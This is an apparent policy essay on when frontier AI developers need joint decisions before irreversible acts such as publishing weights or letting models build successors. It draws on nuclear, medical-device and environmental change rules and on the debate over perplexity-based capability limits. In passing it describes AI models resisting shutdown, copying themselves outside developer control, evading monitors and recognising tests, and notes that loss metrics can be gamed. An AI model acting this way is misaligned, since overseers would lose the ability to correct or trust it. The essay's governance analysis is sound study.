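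AI companies have used their models for years to write code and filter data, which doesn't require a joint decision. Amodei reserves the term "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement) for models that build their successors without human intervention or understanding, and whose successors do the same. AI could not yet do this in November 2026, but he thought it might be able to soon. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Jack Clark put the chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%.

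This kind of development might go well. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self-improvement could end in lost human control* reports Anthropic's view that a well-aligned model might find new ways to keep its successors safe, but that misalignment could compound from one generation to the next. Each model would still run on the developer's computers, as any hosted model does, but going back requires an earlier version that people know to be sound. If a fault appeared after five generations of models that nobody fully understood, the staff might not know which generation had introduced it. An undetected fault could also lead the models to resist being switched off.

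The other premises also apply to a loss of control. It would harm outsiders, one company could cause it, experts disagree about how likely it is, and a few months of testing could be informative. Commercial pressure is also unusually strong, because a company that holds back may fall further behind with each generation of models.

Amodei proposes an initial waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and recommends a longer period. Developers would need to agree on a fixed wait only once. After that, they would have to decide together only whether a model could build its successor without people directing the work.

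### When caution is irreversible too

Sunstein has long argued that holding back is often not the safe choice, though all of this can make it look safe. He writes that if officials delay an Alaskan oil project for five years, people permanently lose the use of that oil during those years. Sunstein (2003) criticised the strongest form of the precautionary principle, which requires regulation even when nobody can show that an activity is likely to do significant harm. He objected that this principle "leads in no direction at all", because regulation and inaction both create risks and it therefore forbids both.

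Delay can cause losses as personal as those from a disaster. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

A group of developers can at least compare the two kinds of loss. Suppose that publishing a model's weights would save 10,000 lives a year, but might also lead to a disaster that killed a million people. A 90-day delay for further tests would lead to about 2,500 deaths, so it would be justified only if the tests reduced the probability of the disaster by at least a quarter of a percentage point. If hosted access could already save 80% of those patients, the delay would lead to only about 500 deaths, and a reduction of one twentieth of a percentage point would be enough. Nobody has exact figures, but to attempt this calculation the group would have to ask who loses from a delay and whether it can help them in some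 other way.

The second version of the example reflects a common reply to Sunstein. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing* accepts that offshore oil drilling and nuclear power both carry risks, but says that using less energy would avoid some of the drilling at no appreciable risk. The risks on each side need not be equal, and a third option may reduce both. For AI, that option is often hosted access or an early release to defenders.

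The imbalance is greatest if one takes the worst outcome seriously. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) sets out the consequences of error for governments deciding whether to sign a treaty that halts frontier development. If they wrongly continue, the result is extinction. If they wrongly halt, they give up economic, scientific, medical and military benefits, and may fall behind countries that refuse to sign or that cheat. Extinction is clearly the worse outcome, but the comparison also depends on how likely each error is, and falling behind could also be permanent. Amodei gives the risk of falling behind as a reason not to pause AI development altogether, since he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

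Concentrated control is the other irreversible harm that caution can cause. If a few companies agree to keep a capability from everyone else while using it themselves, they may pull so far ahead that nobody can catch up. Publishing the capability years later would not restore the earlier competition. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable AI becomes, but it also says that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. Commey's model also allows for one-time losses under controlled access, for example if attackers compromise the provider or political interests capture it. The baseline sets these losses to zero, which favours control, but other runs vary them.

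In June 2026, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard made a sharper version of this complaint about Anthropic (quoted in Willison, 2026). He objected that the company with the best model was using it for frontier research while hindering others from doing the same, which increased the imbalance of power. He suggested that anyone who really wanted to slow self-improvement should do the reverse, with the leading laboratory agreeing not to use its best model for frontier research and everyone else having access to it.

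Howard's proposal would not work as he describes it, because rivals with access to the best model could use it to overtake the leader. The proposal would also do nothing about biological or cyber misuse. But he is right that a restriction is suspect if it binds everyone except the people who imposed it. If developers jointly decide that a model is too dangerous to publish because it could automate AI research, the decision should also bar them from using it for that purpose.

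A decision to withhold a model should also expire, for example after 90 days, unless the group renews it. Developers that wanted to keep the restriction would then have to show what they had learned in that time. Without an expiry date, a few members could keep a temporary restriction in place indefinitely by refusing to reconsider it.

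## Keeping ordinary product updates out

A frontier developer changes its hosted models almost every day. If it had to prove each time that no joint decision was needed, the rule would be nearly as burdensome as voting on every change. Regulators of nuclear plants and medical devices have handled a similar problem for decades by letting companies make most changes without approval, after a written check meant to identify the few that need it.

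### Changes to a nuclear plant

An American nuclear plant's licence rests on a safety report that describes the equipment and analyses possible accidents. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes, tests, and experiments*, usually called rule 50.59, lets the operator depart from that report without permission unless the change meets one of eight criteria. The first four cover changes that would more than minimally increase the likelihood or consequences of an accident, or of a malfunction in important equipment. The next two cover changes that could create a new type of accident or a malfunction with a new result. The last two cover changes that would exceed or alter a design limit for the barriers that hold in radioactive material, and departures from the report's methods of analysis.

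The operator applies the criteria itself. It must keep a written explanation of why each change needed no approval, and send the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a summary at least every two years. The words "more than a minimal" date from a 1999 revision. Before then, an operator needed approval for any change that raised an "unreviewed safety question", and NRC (1999) records the staff's proposal to delete that term and allow minimal increases in risk. A rule for AI developers would need a similar allowance, because almost any update could make a model slightly more useful to somebody dangerous.

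The best-known failure of the nuclear rule was at San Onofre in California. In 2010 and 2011 the operator, Southern California Edison, installed new steam generators, in which hot radioactive water flows through thousands of thin tubes and boils clean water outside them. The company applied the rule's criteria and concluded that the replacement needed no licence amendment apart from a few related changes to technical specifications. In January 2012 one of the new generators leaked. Inspectors found that more than 100 tubes in one reactor's generators had been wearing against each other, and in June 2013 the company announced that it would close the plant permanently. It estimated that the leak had exposed a member of the public to about 0.00005 millirem of radiation, against a yearly limit of 100.

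A design error had made conditions inside the generators harsher than the engineers expected. *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation* (Dapas, Dean and Tracy, 2015) concluded that the rule was still adequate, because the operator had not recognised the error and so could not have considered it when applying the criteria, and because the rule was never meant to verify designs. Dapas, Dean and Tracy were senior NRC officials reviewing their own agency's work. The agency's Inspector General was more critical, and wrote that there was "no assurance" that the NRC had reached the correct conclusion about the amendment (The Hill, *Nuke regulator faulted for California plant oversight*). A former NRC official went further, saying that the operator should have asked for an amendment and that the agency would not have approved the design (World Nuclear News,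 *NRC overlooked San Onofre steam generator problem*).

Both views could be right. The operator may have applied the criteria reasonably, and a full review might still have caught the mistake because other engineers would have looked at the design. A check that relies on a company's own analysis will miss whatever the analysis missed. If an AI developer wrongly believes that its model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, it will honestly answer that no joint decision is needed.

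Supervision of the rule was also weak. Over ten years the plant sent in six updates to its safety report, and NRC staff documented reviews of only two. The Inspector General found that the operator's initial check had left out at least 14 methods of analysis that changed with the new generators.

### Changes to medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears many medical devices through a submission called a 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The manufacturer needs a new clearance for a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness" of the device, or for a major change to its intended use. As with nuclear plants, the company first decides for itself whether a change needs clearance.

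FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) turns this test into a series of questions. A change made only to strengthen security, or only to restore the device to its cleared specification, usually needs no submission. For other changes, the manufacturer considers whether the change creates or alters a risk of serious harm that the cleared device does not already control, requires new controls against such harm, or could significantly affect how well the device performs its medical function. If routine tests then produce an unexpected result, the manufacturer has to go through the questions again.

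The guidance also recognises that ordinary statistics cannot give the probability of many software failures. If the manufacturer cannot estimate the overall probability of harm either, it should judge the risk by severity alone. Developers will often be in the same position when they consider how strangers might misuse a model.

A company can still answer the questions wrongly in its own favour. In 2010 Olympus began selling a redesigned duodenoscope, a flexible instrument that doctors pass down the throat to treat the bile ducts, after deciding that the redesign needed no new submission. The FDA later disagreed, and investigators linked the instrument to outbreaks of drug-resistant infection. Hardware changes like this one now fall under the companion guidance, FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017), but the legal threshold is the same.

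Under a December 2022 law, a manufacturer can also ask the FDA to approve future changes in advance. It submits a plan that describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they might bring. It can then make those changes without a new submission as long as it keeps to the plan. This suits AI software that its maker retrains regularly. The plans are too new to have had a well-known failure, but they can only cover changes that the company foresees.

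### Commitments under environmental law

The US National Environmental Policy Act comes closest to using irreversibility itself as a test. A federal agency must prepare a detailed environmental statement before any major action that would significantly affect the environment. The statement must list "any irreversible and irretrievable commitments of Federal resources", in the wording Congress adopted in 2023. The agency only has to disclose these commitments, but courts have also used the phrase to decide how early the review must happen.

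In 1988, for example, a federal appeals court considered oil and gas leases in two national forests in Montana. Some leases let the government forbid any disturbance of the surface, and the court held that selling these was not an irreversible commitment. The other leases let the government regulate drilling but not refuse it altogether, so it had to finish its review before selling them, even though drilling might be years away. The same reasoning applies to AI contracts. A developer that promises a customer a copy of its weights next spring gives up the choice to withhold them when it signs, so any joint decision has to come before the signature.

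To avoid writing environmental impact statements for trivial acts, agencies list "categorical exclusions", types of action that normally have no significant effect. The agency decides whether an exclusion applies, and is supposed to check for extraordinary circumstances that make a case more serious. In 2009 the agency that regulated offshore drilling used an exclusion to approve BP's exploration plan for the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. The well blew out in April 2010, killing 11 workers on the Deepwater Horizon rig and releasing millions of barrels of oil. The agency created the exclusion in the 1980s, before drilling in very deep water became common, and kept using it after the typical well had become much more dangerous. A list of exempt AI updates could go out of date much faster.

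### When a modified model counts as new

AI law already contains a few tests for distinguishing a new model from a modified one, though lawmakers wrote them for other purposes. The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, so it needs a rule for when a company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a provider too. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this happens only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the modification would have to use more than 10^25. If the company cannot know or estimate the original figure, the Commission's guidelines set fixed thresholds instead, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

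The one-third test does not apply to the original developer. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that any further training by that company, before or after release, is part of the same model's life cycle and never creates a new model. This makes sense in the Act because the company's duties continue throughout that life cycle. The same exemption would undermine a rule about joint decisions, since a developer could keep improving one "model" for years without facing a vote.

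Computation is also a poor measure of the acts that matter most here. Stripping a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of the computation used to train it, and publishing its weights requires no training. Under the one-third test, publishing the weights would not count as a modification, even though it is the most irreversible thing a developer can do with a finished model.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call training computation an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, and treat their thresholds as indications that the facts can override. Under the main criterion, a model is general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language, images or video. A model trained with 10^24 operations that can only transcribe speech meets this criterion but doesn't count as general-purpose,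 because it does one narrow job. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold for updates in words instead of a number. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law largely leaves companies to decide which modifications are substantial enough, though large developers must explain how they decide in their published safety frameworks. This discretion is tolerable when a misjudgment leads to a missing report. But if a misjudgment could lead to a release that no one voted on and that can't be recalled, letting each company define the term would bring back the problem that joint decisions are meant to solve.

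Developers have also set their own rules for when to repeat safety tests. Google DeepMind's framework of May 2024 aimed to retest models whenever effective computation, which also counts improvements in training methods, had grown sixfold, and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 used a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated improvements. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 also covered significant changes in how people could use an existing model, such as releasing its weights. OpenAI's approach is the most useful for joint decisions because it can apply to a dangerous act that leaves the model unchanged. But companies often rewrite these policies, so a joint rule could not simply refer to them.

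### Patches and pivots

Buhai (2025), in *Real Option AI*, offers an economic explanation of why developers make many small releases and a few large ones. In the model, a company privately observes the state of its product, z, which combines technical quality and reputation and changes partly at random:

dz = μ(z)dt + φ(z)dW.

The term μ is the average drift, φ is the size of the random changes, and dW is the random element. The company can pay K₁ for a "patch", such as a fine-tune or a price change, which resets the product to a target state z₁*. Or it can pay a larger amount, K₂, for a "pivot", such as a new base model, which resets it to z₂*. While z stays between two trigger points, β₁ and β₂, the company does best to wait. It patches when z falls to β₁ and pivots when z rises to β₂. If V(z) is the value of the company in state z, each trigger satisfies

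V(βᵢ) = V(zᵢ*) − Kᵢ.

For example, if the company would be worth 100 after a patch that costs 5, it should patch once its value falls to 95. This produces the familiar pattern of quiet periods, bursts of small updates and an occasional big launch.

Reversibility enters the model through debt. If the company defaults, its lenders or a buyer take over and may have to rework the product. Let φ_max be the cost of the harder of the two upgrades to this new owner, T the date of default and r the interest rate. The value lost because of debt is then at most

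E[e^(−r(T − t)) × φ_max].

If a pivot would cost the new owner $2 billion, default is five years away and the interest rate is 5%, the loss is at most about $1.6 billion. This limit holds only if the company otherwise behaves efficiently until default, because an appendix adds a further loss from bad decisions before then. A patch that a new owner could make at no cost causes no such loss, and Buhai predicts that debt should not affect its timing.

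Buhai also lists signs outsiders could use to judge how reversible a company's releases are. They include documented rollback tools, kill switches, "feature flags" that let staff turn off one function without touching the rest, software divided into modules, and release notes that use words such as "reverted" or "restored." Buhai sets out how researchers could test these predictions but has not yet collected the data.

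The signs help in judging whether a developer can withdraw a hosted update, but the distinction between patches and pivots is much less useful for choosing what needs a vote. It is based on the cost to the company or its next owner and ignores harm to everyone else. A new hosted base model counts as a pivot even though its developer can switch it off. Uploading an existing model's weights is cheap and needs no new engineering, but nobody can reverse it. Buhai's proposed method also sorts releases largely by the company's own words, such as "hotfix" or "next-gen", and companies would change their wording if a vote depended on it.

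### A draft trigger

The following draft turns the conditions for a joint decision into a test that a developer's staff could apply quickly. A developer must obtain a joint decision before it does any of these things:

1. Makes weights available to the public, or to more than ten outside organisations, if they would provide a dangerous ability for which the public has no adequate substitute.
2. Publishes a full training recipe for a major gain in ability that rivals are unlikely to find soon.
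3. Opens to the public a hosted model that could cause irreparable harm with a single answer.
4. Gives open internet access to an agent that could keep copies of itself running outside the developer's control.
5. Lets a model develop its successor without people directing the work.

The developer may do everything else on its own authority. The group would still have to list the dangerous abilities and agree on how to measure them.

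The developer applies the test first, as nuclear operators and device makers do, because it knows most about its own plans. It keeps a short written record, and outside reviewers check a sample. After San Onofre, two further precautions seem necessary. Somebody other than the developer should repeat the underlying safety tests for the few acts that come close to the list. If the developer replaces a test, the new result should not count until the reviewers accept the new method. Otherwise a developer whose model failed a hard test could switch to an easier one.

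Updates to hosted models are exempt because the developer can withdraw them, so it should have to show that it can. Buhai suggests certifying how well companies can reverse their actions, using practical measures such as the time they need to roll back a release. A developer might have to restore an earlier version within an hour in a drill every three months. If it failed, it would lose the exemption until it passed. At a developer's request, the group could also approve a plan in advance for actions the developer expects to repeat, as the FDA does.

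### One year at an imaginary developer

Suppose that a developer called Alder takes 240 steps in a year that somebody might want to review. The numbers are invented.

| Act | Number | Joint decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to hosted models' instructions, speed, price or filters | 150 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned versions of hosted models | 24 | 0 |
| New hosted models | 3 | 0 |
| Open releases of small models | 6 | 0 |
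| Open release of last year's best model | 1 | 1 |
| Transfers of weights to selected organisations | 2 | 1 |
| Research papers | 40 | 1 |
| Launches of agent products | 12 | 0 |
| Emergency rollbacks | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | **240** | **3** |

In March Alder launches a hosted model that beats every other model on general tests. It does so without asking anyone, because its staff and an outside laboratory have found that even without filters the model gives no answer that could by itself do irreparable harm. In May Alder lends the weights to four research groups, which is also within its own authority.

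In June, a version fine-tuned for drug companies does unexpectedly well on a test of dangerous biology, so Alder has to answer the five questions again before releasing it. The score is well below the group's limit, and Alder releases the version a week late.

The first vote comes in July, when Alder's researchers want to publish a recipe that halves the cost of training. In September Alder asks to send the model it lent in May to 30 more organisations, which would bring the total to 34. In November it wants to publish the weights of last year's best model. That model ranks only eighth in the world by then, but it would be the first publicly downloadable model able to carry out a whole cyberattack without human help. The group might approve all three requests, perhaps giving defenders a head start before the third.

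Five developers like Alder would bring the group 15 cases a year, or little more than one a month. The list needs to be this narrow because voting on many good acts can outweigh the benefit of stopping a harmful one. In the earlier figures, a majority vote gains 0.547 on each harmful act and loses 0.031 on each good one, and a further 0.1 is lost in holding each vote. If one of Alder's 240 acts is harmful and would cause a loss of 1, voting on all of them leaves society worse off by about 31. Voting on only three acts, including the harmful one, leaves it better off by about 0.19.

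The second result depends on the trigger's catching the harmful act. Let q be the probability that it does. The expected gain from the three votes is

0.547q − 0.031(3 − q) − 0.3,

which is above zero only if q is more than about 68%. A trigger that missed the dangerous act one time in two would waste more than it saved at these values, though it could still be worth having if the possible harm were far greater than the benefits at stake.

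### Splitting, accumulation and new names

A developer could try to avoid a vote by dividing a large step into small ones. If Alder gave its weights to 40 companies in batches of eight, each batch would be below the limit of ten. But the limit applies to the total number of outside organisations that have received the weights, so the second batch would bring the total to 16 and require a vote. For the same reason, Alder could not avoid a vote by publishing half of a model's weights in April and the other half in May, or by spreading a recipe over three papers that each leave out a step. The FDA similarly tells manufacturers to assess simultaneous changes both separately and together.

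Two developers could also split a step between them, deliberately or by accident, by each publishing half of a powerful method. Neither company's records alone would show this. The group would need a shared register of what its members had published and planned to publish, kept by someone who would not pass one company's secrets to another.

Small updates to a hosted model can add up, as successive open releases can, even when the developer doesn't intend to deceive anyone. If twelve monthly updates each raise the model's score on a dangerous task by 4%, the total increase is 60%. A rule that required new safety tests only when an update raised the previous version's score by more than 5% would never apply. If the developer instead had to compare each update with the last fully tested version, and repeat the tests after a 25% increase, the sixth update would require them.

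The nuclear and medical rules differ on how to treat a series of small changes. The FDA wants manufacturers to compare each change with the device it most recently cleared, however many minor changes they have made since. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a nuclear operator adds the changes it has made on its own authority to its safety report, then judges the next change against the updated report. As worded, that rule could allow a long series of minimal increases in risk even if the total was far from minimal. The FDA's approach is better for AI, where improvements arrive much faster.

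Dapas and colleagues found that people can be confused even about what to compare a change with. One sentence in the NRC-endorsed industry guidance on the nuclear rule could lead an operator to compare a revised method of analysis with its previous revision instead of the version in the safety report. The San Onofre evaluations quoted that guidance, although the guidance did not cause the leak. The trigger should therefore name the date and version that each comparison starts from.

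The trigger exempts an open release of weights if the public already has an adequate substitute. A developer could exploit this by publishing a model slightly more dangerous than the best public one, treating it as the new substitute, and then publishing another slightly more dangerous than that. To prevent this, the comparison should exclude models that members of the group have released on their own since the last joint decision. It should still include models from outside the group, since the members' votes can't affect those.

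Relabelling is easier to deal with. The FDA notes that companies call software changes "bug fix", "hot fix", "patch" or "tweak", and treats all of them as design changes. The draft trigger likewise depends on what outsiders will be able to do after the act, whatever the act is called. Alder can't avoid it by calling an open release a "research preview", or by describing 40 recipients as one "consortium", as long as the limit counts the organisations that hold a copy.

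### Emergencies

No rule should have made OpenAI wait before changing GPT-4o's instructions to curb the model's flattery. A developer should always be free to restrict access, tighten filters or return to an earlier version it has already tested, and to report the change afterwards.

The exemption should not cover every change that somebody calls a fix. The FDA warns manufacturers that a correction may need a new submission if it alters the device instead of restoring it. Suppose Alder's filters start blocking questions from hospitals during an epidemic. Loosening them is urgent, but it could let through the dangerous biology answers they block. Alder could give the hospitals separate access at once, because it can end that access later. It could then apply the five questions before loosening the filters for everyone.

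An emergency might occasionally require an irreversible act. If attackers were exploiting a flaw in software that millions of people used, defenders might need a model to run on their own isolated networks. The group could keep a few representatives on call who must decide within 48 hours. If they missed the deadline, the developer should not be free to publish, because the group could still offer hosted access while it finished deciding. Any approval should cover only the model and recipients the emergency requires.

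### Thresholds that age

Any number in the trigger may become wrong as models improve, and limits based on computation go out of date particularly quickly. For example, a limit set at the computation that OpenAI used for GPT-4 would have missed the far more capable Kimi K2.5. The European Commission changed its threshold for general-purpose models between its public consultation and the final guidelines, after concluding that some of its examples were unrepresentative research models. It expects to review the guidelines as technology and markets change.

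The comparison with public substitutes partly adjusts automatically, since a model that needs a vote today may not need one after outsiders publish an equivalent. Other parts of the draft would have to be revised as conditions change. Halving the cost of training might be a major advance one year and routine two years later. The ten-recipient limit could become too loose if models grew more dangerous, or too strict if security improved.

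The group should therefore review the figures every six months and change them by majority vote. The old figures should stay in force until the group agrees on new ones, because if they lapsed automatically, a member that disliked the rule could escape it by delaying the review. Reviewers should check whether developers applied the trigger correctly and also look for harmful acts that it missed. The Macondo approval could have passed a check on whether the agency had used its exclusion properly, even though the exclusion no longer fitted the wells it covered.

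## Capability limits as an alternative trigger

Each condition in the draft trigger concerns something a developer does, such as publishing weights or giving an agent internet access. Developers could instead agree on capability limits, which would apply as soon as a model reached a given level of ability, whatever its developer planned to do with it. OpenAI proposed such limits in November 2026.

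### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. He proposed that they agree on a limit and not cross it until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone, such as a successor to the current monitors that read a model's written reasoning. They would then set the next limit. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it should take effect.

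Eight days later, Sam Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman backed limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability. Landymore (2026) quotes Altman as adding that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures increased and human abilities grew, in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

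### What perplexity measures

A language model reads text as tokens, or word fragments, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. If the N tokens that actually follow had probabilities p₁ to p_N, the perplexity is

PP = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ).

Suppose a model gives the next four tokens of a sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/256, whose fourth root is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each of these tokens a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

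Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss. Stanciuc reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and below 0.8 for OpenAI's latest models. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity has fallen from about 2.7 to 2.2. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, or a perplexity of about 2, but does not know what they will be. On some tasks, models do no better than guessing until their loss falls below a certain level, so a small improvement in prediction could bring a sudden gain in ability. This is a reason for caution as loss approaches a new low, but it also means that developers would have to choose a limit without knowing which abilities it would prevent.

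Scores from different companies are hard to compare. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) explains that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 104. The model that divides the passage into 130 tokens scores 0.80 per token, while the one that divides it into 160 scores 0.65 and appears to have passed Pachocki's window. Dividing the total loss by the number of letters instead would remove the difference. The companies would also have to test their models on the same text, which must not have been in any of the models' training data.

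### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's openness, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but he found three drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

Perplexity measures only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and not the later reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks such as programming. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on an index of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

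OpenAI's own data support the same conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. If developers had agreed in 2023 to go no further than GPT-4's perplexity, they might have delayed almost none of the progress between those two models. But OpenAI's pretraining has improved quickly since GPT-5.3, so a limit might slow its progress more now than in 2023.

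Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily get round a limit by changing training so that a model's loss looks worse while its abilities stay the same. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity on any text containing that letter but could be extremely capable otherwise. A milder trick would be enough. If a model with a score of 0.70 learned to give a probability of one in a trillion to a symbol that made up 1% of the test's tokens, its score would rise to about 0.97, close to that of GPT-3.5. Davidmanheim accepts that this measure would be simple to sabotage deliberately, but thinks most others would be even easier to game. Inspectors might notice such a trick if they had access to the training process, but not from the final score alone.

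The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for this stage and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan therefore wants developers to also track the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

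Anthropic is commenting on a rival's proposal, but independent evidence supports its main objection. Ivanov studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's index of ability rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. Ivanov concludes that a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result also holds for closed models. The effect could be smaller, because developers held to a fixed perplexity would put more effort into other ways of improving their models. Halving the speed would still be a large effect, so the evidence supports adding other measures more than abandoning perplexity.

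### Amodei's delay and waiting period

Dario Amodei's essay of 30 November combined voluntary steps with an outline for legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside each company, a speed limit on self-improvement, and a way to control the pace of frontier development. Anthropic had already decided to delay pretraining its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

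The AI Futures Project's median estimate is that the six-week delay amounts to a postponement of only two to three days, because Anthropic can spend that time finding better methods for the postponed run. But the estimate does not measure any improvement in security or alignment, which was the delay's main purpose.

The same problem would affect any limit that stopped developers from training more capable models but let their research continue. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, warns that companies would keep finding better algorithms, so capabilities could jump when the limit ended or if someone stole their methods. Stein-Perlman and Lifland both prefer to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. This would slow the search for better methods as well as the training of new models, but inspectors would have to distinguish computing used for research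 from that used to serve customers.

Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days combines the two kinds of trigger. It would apply only to models with significantly greater capabilities, and would restrict only their use in improving future models. Lifland estimates that the wait would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months, longer than it would delay AI research itself. Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait would delay that automation by about four weeks if the company kept to the wait throughout. These are medians from a forecasting model with very wide ranges, but they suggest that restricting what a company does with a finished AI model can gain more time than postponing one training run.

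### The White House accord

The accord that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 does not require joint decisions, either for irreversible actions or when a model reaches a capability limit. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories and reports that they agreed to four layers of oversight, internal and external audits, and scrutiny by their boards. None of the reported terms requires a company to get a rival's agreement before it trains, uses or releases a model. If an auditor finds a problem, the company's own managers and directors decide what to do about it.

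Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies' promise is only "morally binding", according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, so a company that broke it would risk its reputation but face no legal penalty.

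Supporters see the framework's voluntary nature as an advantage. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that the companies needed to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. The White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

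Internal controls can prevent some irreversible mistakes, such as the accidental release of WizardLM-2. But a board that believes a dangerous release is safe will approve it, and the unilateralist's curse remains when several companies each rely on their own board. The accord is more useful as a place to negotiate a stronger rule. Altman pointed out that the companies had agreed under the accord to establish standards and best practices, and suggested that discussing perplexity could help them do so.

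### Catching danger before release

A capability trigger can apply before there are any weights to steal. A rule about publication, by contrast, fails if a foreign intelligence service copies a very dangerous model that the developer never published. A capability trigger also covers internal use, such as the tests that led to the break-in at Hugging Face.

One advantage of act triggers is that people can usually agree on whether an act has happened. Anyone can see that a company has published weights, whereas two competent laboratories can test the same model and disagree about its abilities. Pachocki expects models to become more aware that they are being tested, which would make some tests less reliable just as they became more important. But acts inside a company are harder to observe. Outsiders cannot see whether a developer has let a model design its successor unless they have people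 or monitoring systems there.

The main drawback of a capability trigger is that it burdens harmless models. A model may predict text extremely well because it is good at mathematics. Its developer may have removed dangerous biology from its training data, and perplexity on ordinary web pages or code would probably not reveal this. If the model stayed on secure servers and its filters worked, a vote on whether to train it would delay useful work without preventing much harm.

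In the two-period example used earlier to value waiting, hosting a model for the first period and learning whether it was safe to publish was worth 15.2. If the developer had to leave the model untrained for that period, it would lose the 6 that hosted access brings, and the plan would be worth 9.2. Stopping the training would make sense only if possessing the model during the first period carried an expected loss of more than 6. A 6% chance of a theft or loss of control causing a loss of 100 would reach that threshold, as would a 0.6% chance of one causing a loss of 1,000. This assumes that the delay removes the danger completely and that the developer learns as much without the model as with it. Both assumptions favor delay, so the expected loss would have to be higher in practice.

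### Letting ability decide which acts need agreement

A combined rule could use measures of ability to decide when a developer needs to take precautions, and reserve votes for particular acts.

| Stage | Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The model's forecast loss is well below that of the developer's earlier models | Show that the weights will be secure |
| Before use in AI research | The finished model is significantly more capable than its predecessors | Wait for a fixed period and complete safety tests |
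| Before release or wide access | The model has a dangerous ability for which the public has no adequate substitute | Obtain a joint decision on any act in the draft trigger |

Perplexity suits the first stage because, as Kaplan notes, researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Comparing a developer's models only with its own earlier ones also avoids most of the difficulty of comparing companies. A developer would gain little by making its loss look worse, since the second stage tests the finished model. Those tests would also catch gains from reinforcement learning. They should be repeated when later training makes a model much more capable, as judged by whatever test the group uses for modified models.

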